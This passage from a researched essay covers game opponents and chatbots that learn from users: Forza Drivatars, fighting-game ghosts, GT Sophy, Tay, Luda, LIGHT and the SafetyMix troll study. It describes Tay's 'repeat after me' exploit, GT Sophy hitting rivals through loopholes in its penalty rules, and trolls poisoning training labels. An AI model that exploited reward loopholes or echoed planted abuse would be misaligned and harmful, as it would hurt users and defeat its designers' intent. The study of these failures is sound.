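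Press previews of Tekken 8 describe milder habits. PlayStation Blog's *Tekken 8* reports that the more its writer used one special move, the more the ghost used it too. Dot Esports' *Tekken 8 devs think players will push game's limits with Ghost AI* reports that its writer's ghost was soon missing with heavy opening attacks and failing to follow up, just as the writer did. Both are hands-on impressions, written at the publisher's invitation or for a console maker's own site, and neither writer compared the ghost with one trained by another player.

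None of these reports documents a ghost that learned to stall, or one that won by exploiting a flaw in the game's rules or code as its owner had done. In the closest case, the ghost's opponent was the one playing defensively. A player in the forum thread *Shadow Lab and Shadow Points Questions* describes a challenger who only crouched, blocked and hit back. The player's Shadow could not counter this and lost. The player then fought the same opponent, using jumps and attacks that hit a crouching blocker, and saved the matches. The Shadow won the next challenge.

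Some Shadows did stand still, but probably not because they had learned to. In *Shadow not fighting back*, another forum thread, owners complained that their Shadows did nothing when tested. One player replied that the developers had acknowledged a bug in fights against one's own Shadow, then challenged one of the Shadows that owners had complained about and found that it fought normally. Another owner had tried to stop a Shadow from jumping for no reason by making more than 200 recordings, but failed.

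The ghosts in Samurai Shodown, which the Japanese studio SNK released in 2019, used a neural network to imitate their owners but could misrepresent them badly. In *Samurai Shodown’s Dojo Mode Is Pretty Useless*, Wong writes that he recognised his ghost's opening moves, but it then began frantically grabbing, dodging and making light slashes, although he preferred medium and heavy ones. Someone who fought it might have concluded that he won by repeating light slashes. Other players' ghosts floundered too. The game's director, Nobuyuki Kuroki, told Unreal Engine (2019) that weeks of testing had left the team "scratching our heads" about how to improve the system.

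### The case for copying everything

Xbox Wire's *Fear Your Shadow in Killer Instinct* promised that Shadows would make their owners' mistakes, and recommended that players fight their own Shadows to find them. Removing those mistakes would defeat this purpose and make a rival's Shadow poor preparation for fighting the rival. If a friend always opens with the same unpleasant trick, a player can practise the answer against the friend's Shadow as often as necessary, without the friend present.

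Ordinary computer opponents are a poor substitute for human ones. The hardest block and counter with inhuman accuracy, so people beat them by finding gaps in their programming. Hayles said fighting them was in many ways "a different game". 3rd World Geeks' *The Positives and the Problems of Street Fighter 6’s New V-Rival System* (2024) similarly criticises the strongest ordinary opponents in Street Fighter 6, which react to a player's button presses. The writer found V-Rivals more human, though those at the highest ranks still escaped most throws.

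Griebsch adds that a ghost can force its owner to improve. An owner who finds a weakness in the ghost starts attacking it, the ghost learns the attack, and the owner then has to fix the same weakness in their own play. This also works for an exploit if the game offers a defence against it.

Players may also value a ghost because they recognise the person in it. GamesRadar reports that Katsuhiro Harada, the Tekken producer, helped a player preserve the ghost of a brother who had died. If Bandai Namco had removed the brother's bad habits from the ghost, it would have been less like him.

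Faithful ghosts could also help designers, because an exploit that keeps appearing in saved matches is easy to find and study. This benefit is more speculative, since Iron Galaxy and Bandai Namco promoted their ghosts as opponents and training partners, not as a way to find faults in the rules.

### Predictable fights and easy rewards

The same fidelity can make a ghost tedious to fight. In the worked example, an opponent who knows about the trick has no reason to do anything but jump, so every later match is much the same. That may be acceptable to someone preparing for a particular rival, but someone who just wants a good fight gets little from it.

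Rewards gave players a reason to put up with dull fights. Players earned Shadow Points by beating Shadows in Killer Instinct, and from November 2016 they could spend them on purple costumes called Shadow skins, according to the game's official site, Ultra Combo. Most skins cost 30,000 points and some cost 75,000. In the forum thread *How to get your shadow to fight*, one player counted about 25 Shadows worth 1,000 points each that anyone could challenge every day. Beating them all would earn 25,000 points a day, enough for a 75,000-point skin every three days.

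The same player wrote that a Shadow's price reflected how many matches it had fought, not its skill, and that some Shadows with only ten matches fought better than others with over 1,000 wins. Forum members shared the names of easy targets. These players were exploiting the reward system, which didn't require the Shadows to have learned anything dishonest.

Another player in the thread explained how to rig a Shadow's record. The owner creates a second account, uses it to challenge the Shadow on the main account, and loses on purpose. Someone who sounded like a developer replied that a fix was under way and that direct challenges counted towards a Shadow's record only once a day. Nobody in the thread describes deliberately training a Shadow to lose, but Neal's manual warns that owners can do it by accident. An owner who lets a friend land combos, in order to practise interrupting them, teaches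 the Shadow to stand around and get hit.

### What owners could control

Killer Instinct let players choose which matches to save for their Shadow, the AI opponent that imitated them, and this choice could make the Shadow use an exploit more often than the player did. Suppose a player wins half their matches and uses an exploit in 60% of openings when winning and 20% when losing. If every match has the same number of openings, the player uses it in 40% of openings overall. If the player saves only the wins, the Shadow uses it in 60%.

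Saving only victories can also make a Shadow weaker. Neal advised owners to record long, close fights, because easy wins contain little defence for the Shadow to copy. In *Does combo help mode affect the quality of shadows?*, a player regretted saving only "good" matches and advised others to record a greater variety.

Tekken 8 players control their ghost's training by choosing whom they fight. GGRecon's *Tekken 8 Super Ghost Battle explained* says that a ghost learns when its owner fights it with the same character, but learns nothing when the owner fights a ghost of a different character. Players can therefore experiment against a different character's ghost without teaching their own ghost bad habits, which it may be slow to unlearn. However, Esports.gg says that ghosts can also learn from online matches, which would make it harder to prevent them from learning an exploit.

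Gamer Matters' *Street Fighter 6 Will Let You Fight Against AI Bots* reports that Street Fighter 6 players can agree to let Capcom use their matches.

Only the people who supply the data have these controls. Someone tired of a friend's trick can refuse to fight that friend's ghost, but can't remove the trick from its training data.

### When a patch removes the exploit

If a studio patches an exploit but leaves it in a ghost's records, the ghost may keep attempting a move that no longer works. Suppose a Shadow holds 40 matches in which its owner used the exploit in 40% of openings. If each new match replaces an old one, the owner would have to save 30 matches without the exploit to lower the rate to 10%.

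In its update notes for Street Fighter 6, which Perfectly Nintendo reproduces, Capcom warns that V-Rivals may not be able to handle the newest techniques until the system has learned a new version of the game.

The werewolf Sabrewulf once had an unblockable attack sequence in Killer Instinct. According to Infil's *A History of Killer Instinct*, the developers removed it in a balance change before Shadows existed, so no Shadow could have learned it while it worked.

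Gamer Matters' *Killer Instinct’s Coolest Feature Lives On In Tekken 8* reports that Tekken 8's servers delete a ghost after 30 days unless its owner updates it by fighting it, which restarts the count. An abandoned ghost's exploits would therefore disappear within a month, while an active ghost would lose them only as its owner taught it something else.

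## The measures studios took and what each one cost

Turn 10 tried several ways of restraining its Drivatars before it stopped copying players altogether. In 2013 it kept some kinds of driving out of the recordings. In 2015 it gave players an option to make the cars less aggressive, and by 2020 it also barred some cars from hitting the player on purpose. GT Sophy never copied players, but Sony still had to train it in racing etiquette, and described in detail how hard that was.

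### Keeping bad driving out of the recordings

A recording filter is a rule that keeps certain player conduct out of the training data. Shortly before the release of Forza Motorsport 5, Greenawalt said in an interview that ScreenCrush quotes that the game's system was "not even allowed to record driving backwards, doing donuts on the track". A donut is a tight circle driven with the wheels spinning. Brian Ekberg told Siliconera that the Drivatar would stop paying attention if a player turned round and drove against the traffic. A player could therefore spoil an online race this way without teaching a Drivatar to do the same.

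Neither of them explained how the filter recognised such driving, but a simple version needs only the car's speed in the direction of the track:

forward speed = v × cos θ

Here v is the car's speed and θ is the angle between its direction of travel and the track's. At 100 km/h, a car going the right way has a forward speed of +100 km/h, and one going the wrong way has a forward speed of −100 km/h. The filter could stop recording whenever the forward speed is negative. Nobody has to judge what the player meant, because there is no good reason to drive the wrong way for long in a race.

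Ramming is harder to filter out because it looks much like good racing. A driver who brakes late may be passing a rival on the inside of a corner or using the rival's car to slow down. In both cases, the driver is going the right way, fast and close to another car. At 180 km/h, a car covers 10 metres in a fifth of a second, so a tiny difference in braking can separate a clean pass from a collision. A filter that deleted all late braking would also delete much of the overtaking.

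Deleting every collision wouldn't solve the problem either. It would throw out cases where another driver hit the player, and leave the driving just before each impact in the data. A Drivatar could still learn to arrive at a corner too fast, and would then hit whoever was there.

A filter also works only on conduct that somebody has thought of in advance. In Operation Sports, Greenawalt gave the example of braking in front of a following car. The system could learn this trick without identifying it, but a programmer would have to define it to filter it out.

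Turn 10's later work on penalties for human players shows how difficult it is to define a foul. Turn 10 Studios' *In the Garage* (2024) describes how designers first wrote simple rules to decide who was at fault in a collision, but a rule that was right for some collisions was wrong for others. The studio then trained a neural network on collisions that its staff had labelled by hand. The network receives data from about seven seconds on either side of the first contact, including the cars' positions, speeds, steering and braking. Its first version had no data on which parts of the cars had touched, so it could not reliably detect when one had run into the back of another. Turn 10 estimates that the network judged 80% of collisions correctly when the game came out in October 2023, and about 89% a year later.

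Turn 10 built this network to penalise people, and the 2023 game had no Drivatar player data to filter. But a filter for ramming would have to make the same judgement. Suppose a game applied one to 1,000 recorded collisions, half of them the recorded player's fault, and the filter was right 89% of the time in both halves. It would remove 445 of the 500 fouls, but also 55 collisions in which the player had done nothing wrong. Fouls would fall from 50% of the collisions to 11% of those left, and a Drivatar could still learn from the 55 fouls that remained.

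Such a filter would take a lot of labour. Players of the 2023 game sometimes had more than a million collisions in a day, and for most of the first year one person did nearly all the labelling. Turn 10 then added full-time staff, who reviewed up to 1,000 incidents a week. By March 2024 the network was more accurate overall than at release, but it wrongly blamed players in as many as 10 of every 100 collisions, up from about 4. A filter with this fault would discard more records of people who were racing properly when somebody hit them.

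The 2013 filter was much cruder and had little downside, because few people want an opponent that drives backwards, even if their friend drives that way. If the filter stopped recording whenever a car faced the wrong way, though, it would have left out how people recover from a spin.

It is hard to tell how well the filter worked. Players complained that Drivatars rammed, shoved and braked abruptly, but not that they drove against the traffic. This would be consistent with a filter that caught only the obvious griefing, but a controller that follows a racing line would be unlikely to drive against the traffic even without a filter. The filter also didn't make the data clean. Dexerto, summarising an interview that Greenawalt gave to Ars Technica in 2020, reports that the cars showed "weird inaccuracies" after the move to servers, and that the developers had to find a way to classify and refine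 the system's training data. It doesn't specify which driving they removed.

### The option to limit aggression

Two years after the first filters, Turn 10 still expected trouble from its players' driving. Bill Giese, a creative director at the studio, said in GamesRadar+'s *The AI drivers in Forza 6 think rain is weird* that people who play the career mode, where the opponents are Drivatars, want to win and don't care who is in the way. "They're gonna bounce, they're gonna T-bone," he said. People who mostly race online against other humans are more polite, and their Drivatars are "cleaner". When online racers tried the career mode, they were shocked by how aggressive the career players' Drivatars were.

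Giese's account is some of the better evidence that Drivatars learned to ram from players, because he compared two groups of players and described the same difference between their Drivatars. But he gave no figures, and he may have assumed that the Drivatars differed because the players did. His account also suggests how the problem arose. A career player who rams a Drivatar upsets nobody, but the Drivatar trained on that race may later ram a player who minds.

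Turn 10 responded in Forza Motorsport 6 with an option that each player could switch on. In Gamereactor's *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing*, Greenawalt said it would make the cars "more professional" while preserving "all their humanity". A forum FAQ titled *Forza Motorsport 6* listed it as a "Professionalism option to restrict griefing". The option became "Limit Aggression", which, according to Forza Support, prevents blocking and sideswiping.

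An option like this is a runtime rule, a hand-written limit on what a trained agent may do during play, whatever it has learned. Turn 10 had brought millions of data points into the new game from Forza Motorsport 5 and Forza Horizon 2, and a runtime rule could restrain the Drivatars without the studio having to find the bad driving in that data and retrain them.

The simplest kind of runtime rule deletes the forbidden action and leaves the others. Suppose a Drivatar catches a slower car in a corner and has learned to push it aside with a probability of 0.6, wait behind it with 0.3 and pass cleanly with 0.1. If the rule forbids pushing, the game divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4, so that they add up to 1. The Drivatar no longer pushes cars aside and passes cleanly 25% of the time, but it waits behind them 75% of the time, while its owner waits only 30% of the time.

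Turn 10's option may have worked differently, but some players did notice timid driving. In *Limit aggression*, one player thought the option toned the cars down a little, and wrote that some of them left so much room on the straights that they slowed themselves down and that one swerved into a tyre wall.

Some players of Forza Motorsport 7 claimed that racing was cleaner with the limit off, and several concluded that Turn 10 had reversed the setting. One of them instead believed that with the limit on, the cars followed their line and ignored everybody else, while with it off they tried to avoid the cars around them, unless a particular Drivatar was nasty. As proof, he told others to park across a hairpin with the limit on and watch the field pile up. Other players noticed no difference, and one thought the limit reduced hits from behind but not from the side. Nobody in the discussion supported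 these claims with counts of collisions.

The explanation is at least possible, because a car needs to react to its neighbours both to attack them and to avoid them. Suppose an unrestricted car hits the player five times on purpose and five times by accident in 100 close encounters. A limit that stopped it from reacting to other cars would prevent the five attacks. But if accidents rose to 15, the player would take 15 hits instead of ten and would reasonably think the switch worked backwards.

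### A ban on deliberate contact by strangers

By 2020, Forza also had a runtime rule that applied regardless of the player's settings. Dexerto reports that Drivatars based on people outside a player's circle of friends could not deliberately make contact with the player's car, even if those people drove that way. Greenawalt explained that Forza's audience ranged from strict simulation racers to people who "just want to come in and smash everything up", and a Drivatar trained by one kind of player might race against the other.

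The rule makes sense socially, because a player who knows that a friend rams other cars may enjoy being rammed by that friend's car but is unlikely to enjoy it from a stranger's. It also causes less noticeable loss of likeness than a ban on all contact, because hardly anyone can tell whether a stranger's Drivatar drives like the stranger.

The rule covers only deliberate contact, so it may not apply to a car that hits a player while steering for its racing line. The studio would have to improve the code for avoiding other cars to stop these collisions as well. Greenawalt gave no figures for collisions before and after the rule, so nobody outside the studio can tell how much difference it made.

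The rule also matters for bowie knife99, because almost everybody who met the car was a stranger to its owner. If Forza Horizon 6 kept the rule and it worked, the car could not have been copying its owner's deliberate ramming. But Greenawalt spoke six years before that game came out, and a different studio made it, so the rule may no longer have applied.

### Training that ends before the game is released

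Turn 10's most drastic measure was to use no player data in the 2023 Forza Motorsport and to finish training the cars before the game went on sale.

The main benefit to a studio of finishing training before release is that it sells the same computer-controlled drivers it tested. However many players drive dirty after release, they cannot make those drivers worse. Forza Motorsport 5 kept collecting data from buyers after its release in November 2013, so no test beforehand could reveal how the opponents would behave by Christmas.

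Cars that don't learn after release can't get better either. If players discover that the cars always give way at a certain corner, the trick will work in every race until the studio releases an update. Stopping the learning also doesn't guarantee clean driving, since the 2023 cars still ran into players. According to Gamer Matters, Turn 10 taught them to drive as fast as the fastest real drivers. Lap times don't measure how a driver treats nearby cars, so a studio that trains for speed has to add clean driving separately.

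The price in likeness was total, because nothing of a friend's driving remained in the car that carried the friend's name.

### How Sony made GT Sophy less aggressive

Sony AI tried to teach its agents manners during training, first by subtracting points for every collision, whoever had caused it. Sony AI reports that the agents were sometimes too cautious and braked or gave way when rivals came near. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained one agent with very large penalties. It pulled over to the side of the road, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round alone.

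A small calculation explains why. Suppose that passing a car earns the agent 5 points and that it touches the other car in 10% of attempts. On average, an attempt is worth:

5 − 0.1 × penalty

With a penalty of 20, the attempt is worth 3 points, so the agent will try it. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that value to −5, so the agent does better by staying behind.

Sony therefore tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. The researchers considered training a classifier to assign blame, as Turn 10 later did, but they didn't have enough labelled collisions. Instead, they talked to stewards, who referee races, and wrote rules by hand. Every version had loopholes, and the agent found ways to hit opponents without losing points. Just over a week before the agents' first public event, in July 2021, they raced against staff of Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo,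 and pushed their cars out of the way. The staff warned that driving like this would get the agents thrown out of the event.

Basing the penalty on fault alone had failed, so Sony combined the two approaches. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, give the terms, which in simplified form are:

total penalty = a × contact + b × (speed difference)² + c × unsporting contact

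The first term applies whenever the agent touches another car, regardless of fault. The second applies when it hits a car in front, and grows with the square of the difference in the cars' velocities, so the penalty is 25 times as large at a difference of 10 metres per second as at 2. The third applies if the agent hits a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or is in a collision in a bend, unless the other car ran into the back of it. Sony used this term only on the Circuit de la Sarthe, where speeds are very high. The researchers set the weights a, b and c by hand for each track.

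The first term closes the loopholes by penalizing every contact. It can be small because the other two add heavier penalties for the worst collisions. The agent no longer became timid, and Sony AI attributes this partly to the agent's better driving around other cars. In the example above, if practice reduces the risk of contact from 10% to 2%, an attempt to pass is worth 3 points even with a penalty of 100.

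Sony also credits the choice of opponents in training. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions when they later raced GT Sophy. Agents that trained against aggressive cars learned that being near another car usually ended in a crash, so they kept away and were easy to beat. An agent trained to imitate would have copied the aggressive cars, but one that learns from reward may do the opposite of what badly behaved people or cars around it do.

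There is better evidence that Sony's penalties worked than that any of Turn 10's measures did. Wurman and colleagues trained versions of the agent with some or all of the collision penalties removed and raced them against the full version. The altered versions were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsporting. In a rematch in October 2021, the full version beat a team of four top human players by 104 points to 52. But in the race at the Circuit de la Sarthe, its cars received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. These counts come from a single race, so they show only that the agent's conduct was roughly comparable to that of very good human drivers.

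Training the agent to drive in traffic took 21 PlayStations between seven and 12 days. Versions saved at different points in the training behaved differently, so a committee reviewed them and Polyphony's test drivers raced the best ones. The crowded start at Sarthe caused so much bumping that the team used a separate version of the agent for the first 2,100 metres. The team's leading car still collided with a human-driven car in the first chicane (a tight sequence of bends) and fell to last place, but it recovered to win.

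GT Sophy was never meant to resemble a particular player, so Sony had no such likeness to lose. But beating champions is a different aim from being pleasant to race, and Sony AI says it later had to give the agent a temperament that players of all levels would enjoy. *Gran Turismo 7 Power Pack DLC coming December 4* (PlayStation Blog, 2025) lists a third version of Sophy as part of a paid addition to the game.

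### When a friend's car no longer drives like the friend

Each of Turn 10's Drivatars imitated a particular player, and restraining them made them more alike. Suppose three friends ram other cars at 0%, 10% and 60% of their opportunities. With a 5% limit, their Drivatars would ram at 0%, 5% and 5%. The second and third friends are very different to race against, but their Drivatars would ram equally often. A complete ban would remove the difference in ramming between all three.

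The Drivatars could still differ in where they brake and which line they take, but people may not recognise a friend from these differences. One player in *Drivatar tech and behavior* had never felt he was racing his friends. In the same thread, the uncle whose nephew rammed other cars but had a tame Drivatar concluded that only races between real people should use real names. For other races he wanted 40 to 60 invented drivers, each with a distinct way of reacting to nearby cars. Players would get to know these drivers over a career.

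The argument for safe opponents is that the player who suffers from a bad habit is rarely the one who taught it. Someone starting a career race usually hasn't asked to face a friend's faults, let alone a stranger's. Being rammed on the last lap wastes 20 minutes of good driving, which is a greater loss than missing the amusement of being rammed by a car that drives like a friend.

Some people enjoy rude opponents. Iwaniuk, previewing the 2023 Forza Motorsport for PC Gamer, loved how "downright reckless" its cars were on the first lap and begged Turn 10 not to tone them down. Windows Central's writer wished that more racing games had opponents with as much personality as bowie knife99. But the cars Iwaniuk enjoyed had not learned from players, so a studio can make lively, even rude, opponents without copying anyone. Only player data can supply a likeness to a particular person. A game could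 offer that likeness, faults included, to players who choose to race a friend's Drivatar, and restrain the cars in all other races.

Creatures and ghosts need less of this protection because their designers left the player to correct most bad behaviour. The table includes them for comparison.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording filter (Forza, 2013) | Learning to drive backwards or do donuts | Rams that look like late braking, and any trick nobody has defined | Little for a crude filter, but much labelling for one that judges fault |
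| "Limit Aggression" option (Forza, from 2015) | Blocking and sideswiping, according to Forza Support | Collisions caused by following the racing line | Likeness, and possibly more accidents, as some players claimed |
| Ban on deliberate contact by strangers' Drivatars (Forza, by 2020) | Intentional rams by strangers' cars | Accidental contact, and rams by friends' cars | Likeness to people the player mostly doesn't know |
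| Training before release, without player data (Forza, 2023) | All copying of players' bad driving | Faults in the game's own code and training | All likeness in driving, and any improvement without an update |
| Collision penalties (GT Sophy, 2021) | Most deliberate pushing and ramming | Some contact in crowded corners | Timid driving if the penalties are too high, and long training and testing |
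| Slapping a creature (Black & White) | A habit that the player notices and punishes in time | Lessons that the player doesn't notice | Fear, and the loss of good habits if the slap comes at the wrong moment |
| Choosing which matches a ghost learns from (Killer Instinct) | Tricks that the owner doesn't want copied | Tricks that the owner wants to keep | A less faithful ghost, and a weaker one if the owner saves only easy wins |

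## Chatbots that took their conduct from users' words

Long before bowie knife99, chatbots (programs that converse in writing) had a reputation for learning bad behaviour from their users. This should be easier to check for a chatbot than for a racing car, because anyone with the company's records can search them for an offensive sentence and see who typed it and when.

### Tay and "repeat after me"

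Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Within a day Tay had denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known game developer, and Microsoft took it offline.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. On Thursday, according to Ingram (2016), the company called Tay a machine learning project and said, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that a spokesperson also blamed a "coordinated effort by some users". On Friday, Microsoft wrote in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that "a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". It took full responsibility for not foreseeing this, but didn't name the vulnerability.

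Outsiders soon found a likely explanation for Tay's offensive posts. If a user sent Tay a message containing the words "repeat after me", it posted whatever came next. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) gathered evidence from Twitter that users were exploiting this function. IFLScience concluded that Tay had parroted its users, and that the real failure was that its makers had not foreseen this. On that view, Tay learned nothing from its users. One message was enough to make it post an insult, whereas a Drivatar would copy ramming only if its owner rammed often.

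The echo function can't explain all of Tay's offensive replies. In a press report held in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, a user innocently asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". The report concludes that Tay had absorbed the trolls' language and was using it unprompted.

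That is possible, but Microsoft had also built Tay from public data, and abuse left in that data could have produced the same reply. Another report in the AI Incident Database quotes two posts about Caitlyn Jenner that nobody had asked Tay to repeat. One called her a hero and a beautiful woman, and the other denied that she was a real woman. A program that recombines many people's sentences could easily contradict itself like this, whether those people wrote before or after its release.

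None of these accounts includes a count of the abusive posts that only repeated what a user had just typed, so the share that Tay learned from its users is unknown. Microsoft could have worked it out from its logs. If users had typed a phrase in earlier conversations and it was missing from the original data, Tay probably learned it from them. If the user had typed it a moment before, Tay was probably repeating it.

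### Luda's second-hand sentences

Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, copied people much more directly. The startup Scatter Lab released it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021) reports that Luda attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. When asked about lesbians, Luda replied that it hated them and that they were "creepy". It called the seats reserved for pregnant women on public transport "disgusting". Scatter Lab suspended the service on 12 January 2021.

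Some users drew Luda into sexual conversations and posted accounts of how they had "trained" it. Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, denied that this was another Tay, saying in The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) that the system would not immediately learn from users' conversations. Kim had an obvious interest in saying so, but South Korea's privacy regulator found a source for Luda's words other than those conversations.

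According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab had trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of two of its other apps, which collected their private chats from the messaging service KakaoTalk. The company also put 100 million messages by women in their twenties into a database, and Luda answered by selecting one of them. So Luda's sentences came from real people, but mostly not from the people it was talking to. The users who boasted of training it had probably just found questions that brought up the sentences they wanted.

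The people who wrote the messages may not have been bigots either. Someone might have written "I hate them, they're creepy" about spiders, and Luda could have used that sentence to answer a question about lesbians. As with the cars in the averaging example, harmless data could produce harmful conduct. Several of Luda's reported replies would fit this explanation because they don't name any group. Asked about transgender people, it answered "I said I don't like them", according to Free Malaysia Today's *S. Korean chatbot taken down because it ‘despised’ gays* (2021). Checking this explanation would require looking up what each sentence originally referred to. That is no longer possible if Scatter Lab carried out its plan, reported in Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*, to destroy the whole database and the model.

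Scatter Lab had tried to prevent offensive replies. Kim told Kim Jung-min and Sarah Chea (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that about 2,000 people had tested Luda for six months and that the company had banned words on the basis of their conversations. Then 820,000 people used it. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would think of a particular way to draw out an abusive reply. The chance that at least one of the 2,000 testers would find it is:

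1 − 0.9999^2000 ≈ 0.18

Among 820,000 users, about 82 would find it, and any of them could post it for the rest to try.

The regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for eight privacy violations, not for hate speech. A clause about "new service development" in the apps' terms did not count as consent to build a chatbot. The company had also kept the data of people who had closed their accounts (Jo, *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*). In June 2025 a Seoul court ordered Scatter Lab to pay users 100,000 to 400,000 won each in compensation, and the company appealed (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*).

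Luda returned in October 2022 with a model that composed new sentences and a rule that blocked sentences written by real people. Scatter Lab also began to detect and penalise abusive users. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that 99.56% of Luda's replies in a random sample were safe. At that rate, about one reply in 227 is unsafe, and a user who received 300 replies would have a 73% chance of seeing at least one unsafe reply if the failures were independent. A user trying to provoke one might need far fewer replies.

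### A game that retrained its characters on players' dialogue

LIGHT, an online role-playing game from Facebook's AI researchers, is a clearer case of learning from players, because the researchers retrained its characters on what players wrote and tested them after each round. *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek et al., 2020) describes a medieval fantasy world in which a player and a computer-controlled character each receive a name and a backstory. They talk for six turns each, and an automated "dungeon master" awards the player stars for lines that suit the role and the conversation.

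A model chose the most suitable line for each character from a fixed stock, all of which the researchers had already checked for offensive language. A safety classifier, a program that labels text as safe or unsafe, also checked what the player and the character said.

The models had already trained on 1.5 billion examples from the discussion site Reddit. The researchers trained the first version on role-play by paid workers, then added 50,982 lines that players had written. They released the retrained characters, collected another 180,010 lines and trained again. In all, 13,188 people played. The researchers used only the players' lines as examples to copy, because the characters' own lines might contain mistakes.

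Shuster and colleagues measured what the models had learned by giving them conversations from the game, each with 20 possible replies, one of which the player had written. Random guessing would pick the player's reply 5% of the time. The first models picked it 81.6% of the time, the second 84.6% and the third 87.6%. The characters almost certainly learned from players. The players' lines also cost about a fifth as much as those of paid workers.

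The effect on players was smaller. Adding their dialogue raised the share who went on to another conversation by 1.3 percentage points, give or take 0.7. For one of the models it rose from 72.2% to 73.6%. If c is the chance that a player continues after each conversation, the average number of conversations per visit is:

1 / (1 − c)

This rises from about 3.6 to 3.8.

Players wrote more violently than the paid workers, using "stab" 8.5 times as often and "kills" 4.9 times as often. But they also used "smiles" 12.9 times as often and "hug" 3.7 times as often, so they seem to have wanted more excitement of every kind. Shuster and colleagues did not report whether the retrained characters became more aggressive. They also pointed out that a thief threatening to steal another character's money is much less offensive than a digital assistant threatening to steal its user's. A filter that removed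 every threat would have removed much of the role-play.

Removing poor-quality play didn't help either. When the researchers dropped the conversations with the lowest star ratings, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.7%, and a stricter cut lowered it to 85.4%. But the stars measured how well a line fitted the role, not whether the player meant harm, so a spiteful player who stayed in character might score well.

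### Separating helpful users from trolls

Two years later, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), including the LIGHT researcher Jason Weston, studied users who deliberately teach a system the wrong thing. Their paper, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, introduced SafetyMix, a test that simulates users who supply messages and label each one safe or unsafe. A classifier then learns from their labels. Helpers always label correctly, while ordinary trolls give the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers made half the users trolls, so about 40% of the labels were wrong.

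To find suspicious labels, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They repeated this for each part. One method then dropped every example on which the model and the user disagreed. Another dropped all of a user's examples if the model disagreed with that user too often. A combined method dropped all examples from the worst users and only the suspicious examples from everyone else.

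The researchers also tried a softer method that gives each example a trust score:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other examples, and α sets how much each counts. Suppose α is 0.5 and f is 0.5 for a message, meaning the model rates the label as equally likely to be right or wrong. The score is 0.7 if the user's other examples average 0.9, and 0.4 if they average 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the method keeps the message from the reliable user and drops the same message from the unreliable one.

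The table gives the classifier's error rate on correctly labelled messages. Guessing would give 50%, and training on helpers alone gave 4%. Lazy trolls label carelessly instead of maliciously, and "gaslight" trolls submit only subtly worded abuse and mark all of it safe.

| Method | Ordinary trolls | Lazy trolls | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Drop suspicious examples | 19% | 8% | 31% |
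| Drop suspicious users | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Drop the worst users and others' suspicious examples | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Trust score | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Drop all troll data, knowing who the trolls are | 8% | 6% | 5% |

The combined method worked best against ordinary trolls and came close to what perfect knowledge would achieve. It did so even though only 54% of the examples it flagged were troll examples. It caught 83% of all troll examples. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

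No method did better against gaslight trolls than training on unfiltered data. Dropping suspicious users raised the error rate to 38%, even though every example removed came from a troll. Ju and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was that the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse to learn from.

This failure matters for games because player data usually has no labels either. A system that imitates players treats everything it records as worth copying, which has much the same effect as a gaslight troll marking all abuse as safe. Ju and colleagues made the same point about messages that people had sent to Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Paid reviewers judged 31% of the messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those, or about 13% of the total, to be rude or inappropriate. The researchers sorted the messages with an existing safety classifier trained on other data.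 Considering a user's other messages as well worked better than judging each message separately.

A racing studio could do something similar with late braking, which Forza's recording filters could not easily judge. If a driver hits someone in 30 of 100 close corners and most drivers do so in only three, the studio has good reason to leave that driver's close racing out of the training data. It would still need a reliable standard for counting hits, just as BlenderBot needed a classifier that trolls had not trained.

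Both studies used small models by today's standards, and the trolls in SafetyMix were simulated. Ju and colleagues also didn't test whether errors would build up if a company repeatedly retrained its system. Real users also adapt. Song, Hong and colleagues studied more than six million exchanges with the commercial chatbot SimSimi. Their paper, *Detecting Offensive Language in an Open Chatbot Platform*, notes that people get past filters by deliberately misspelling words.

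### Darth Vader in Fortnite

A character can also swear at players without having learned from them. On 16 May 2025, Epic Games let players of its shooter Fortnite talk to an AI version of the Star Wars villain Darth Vader. *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (Epic Games, 2025) lists Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose language model, among the models behind the character.

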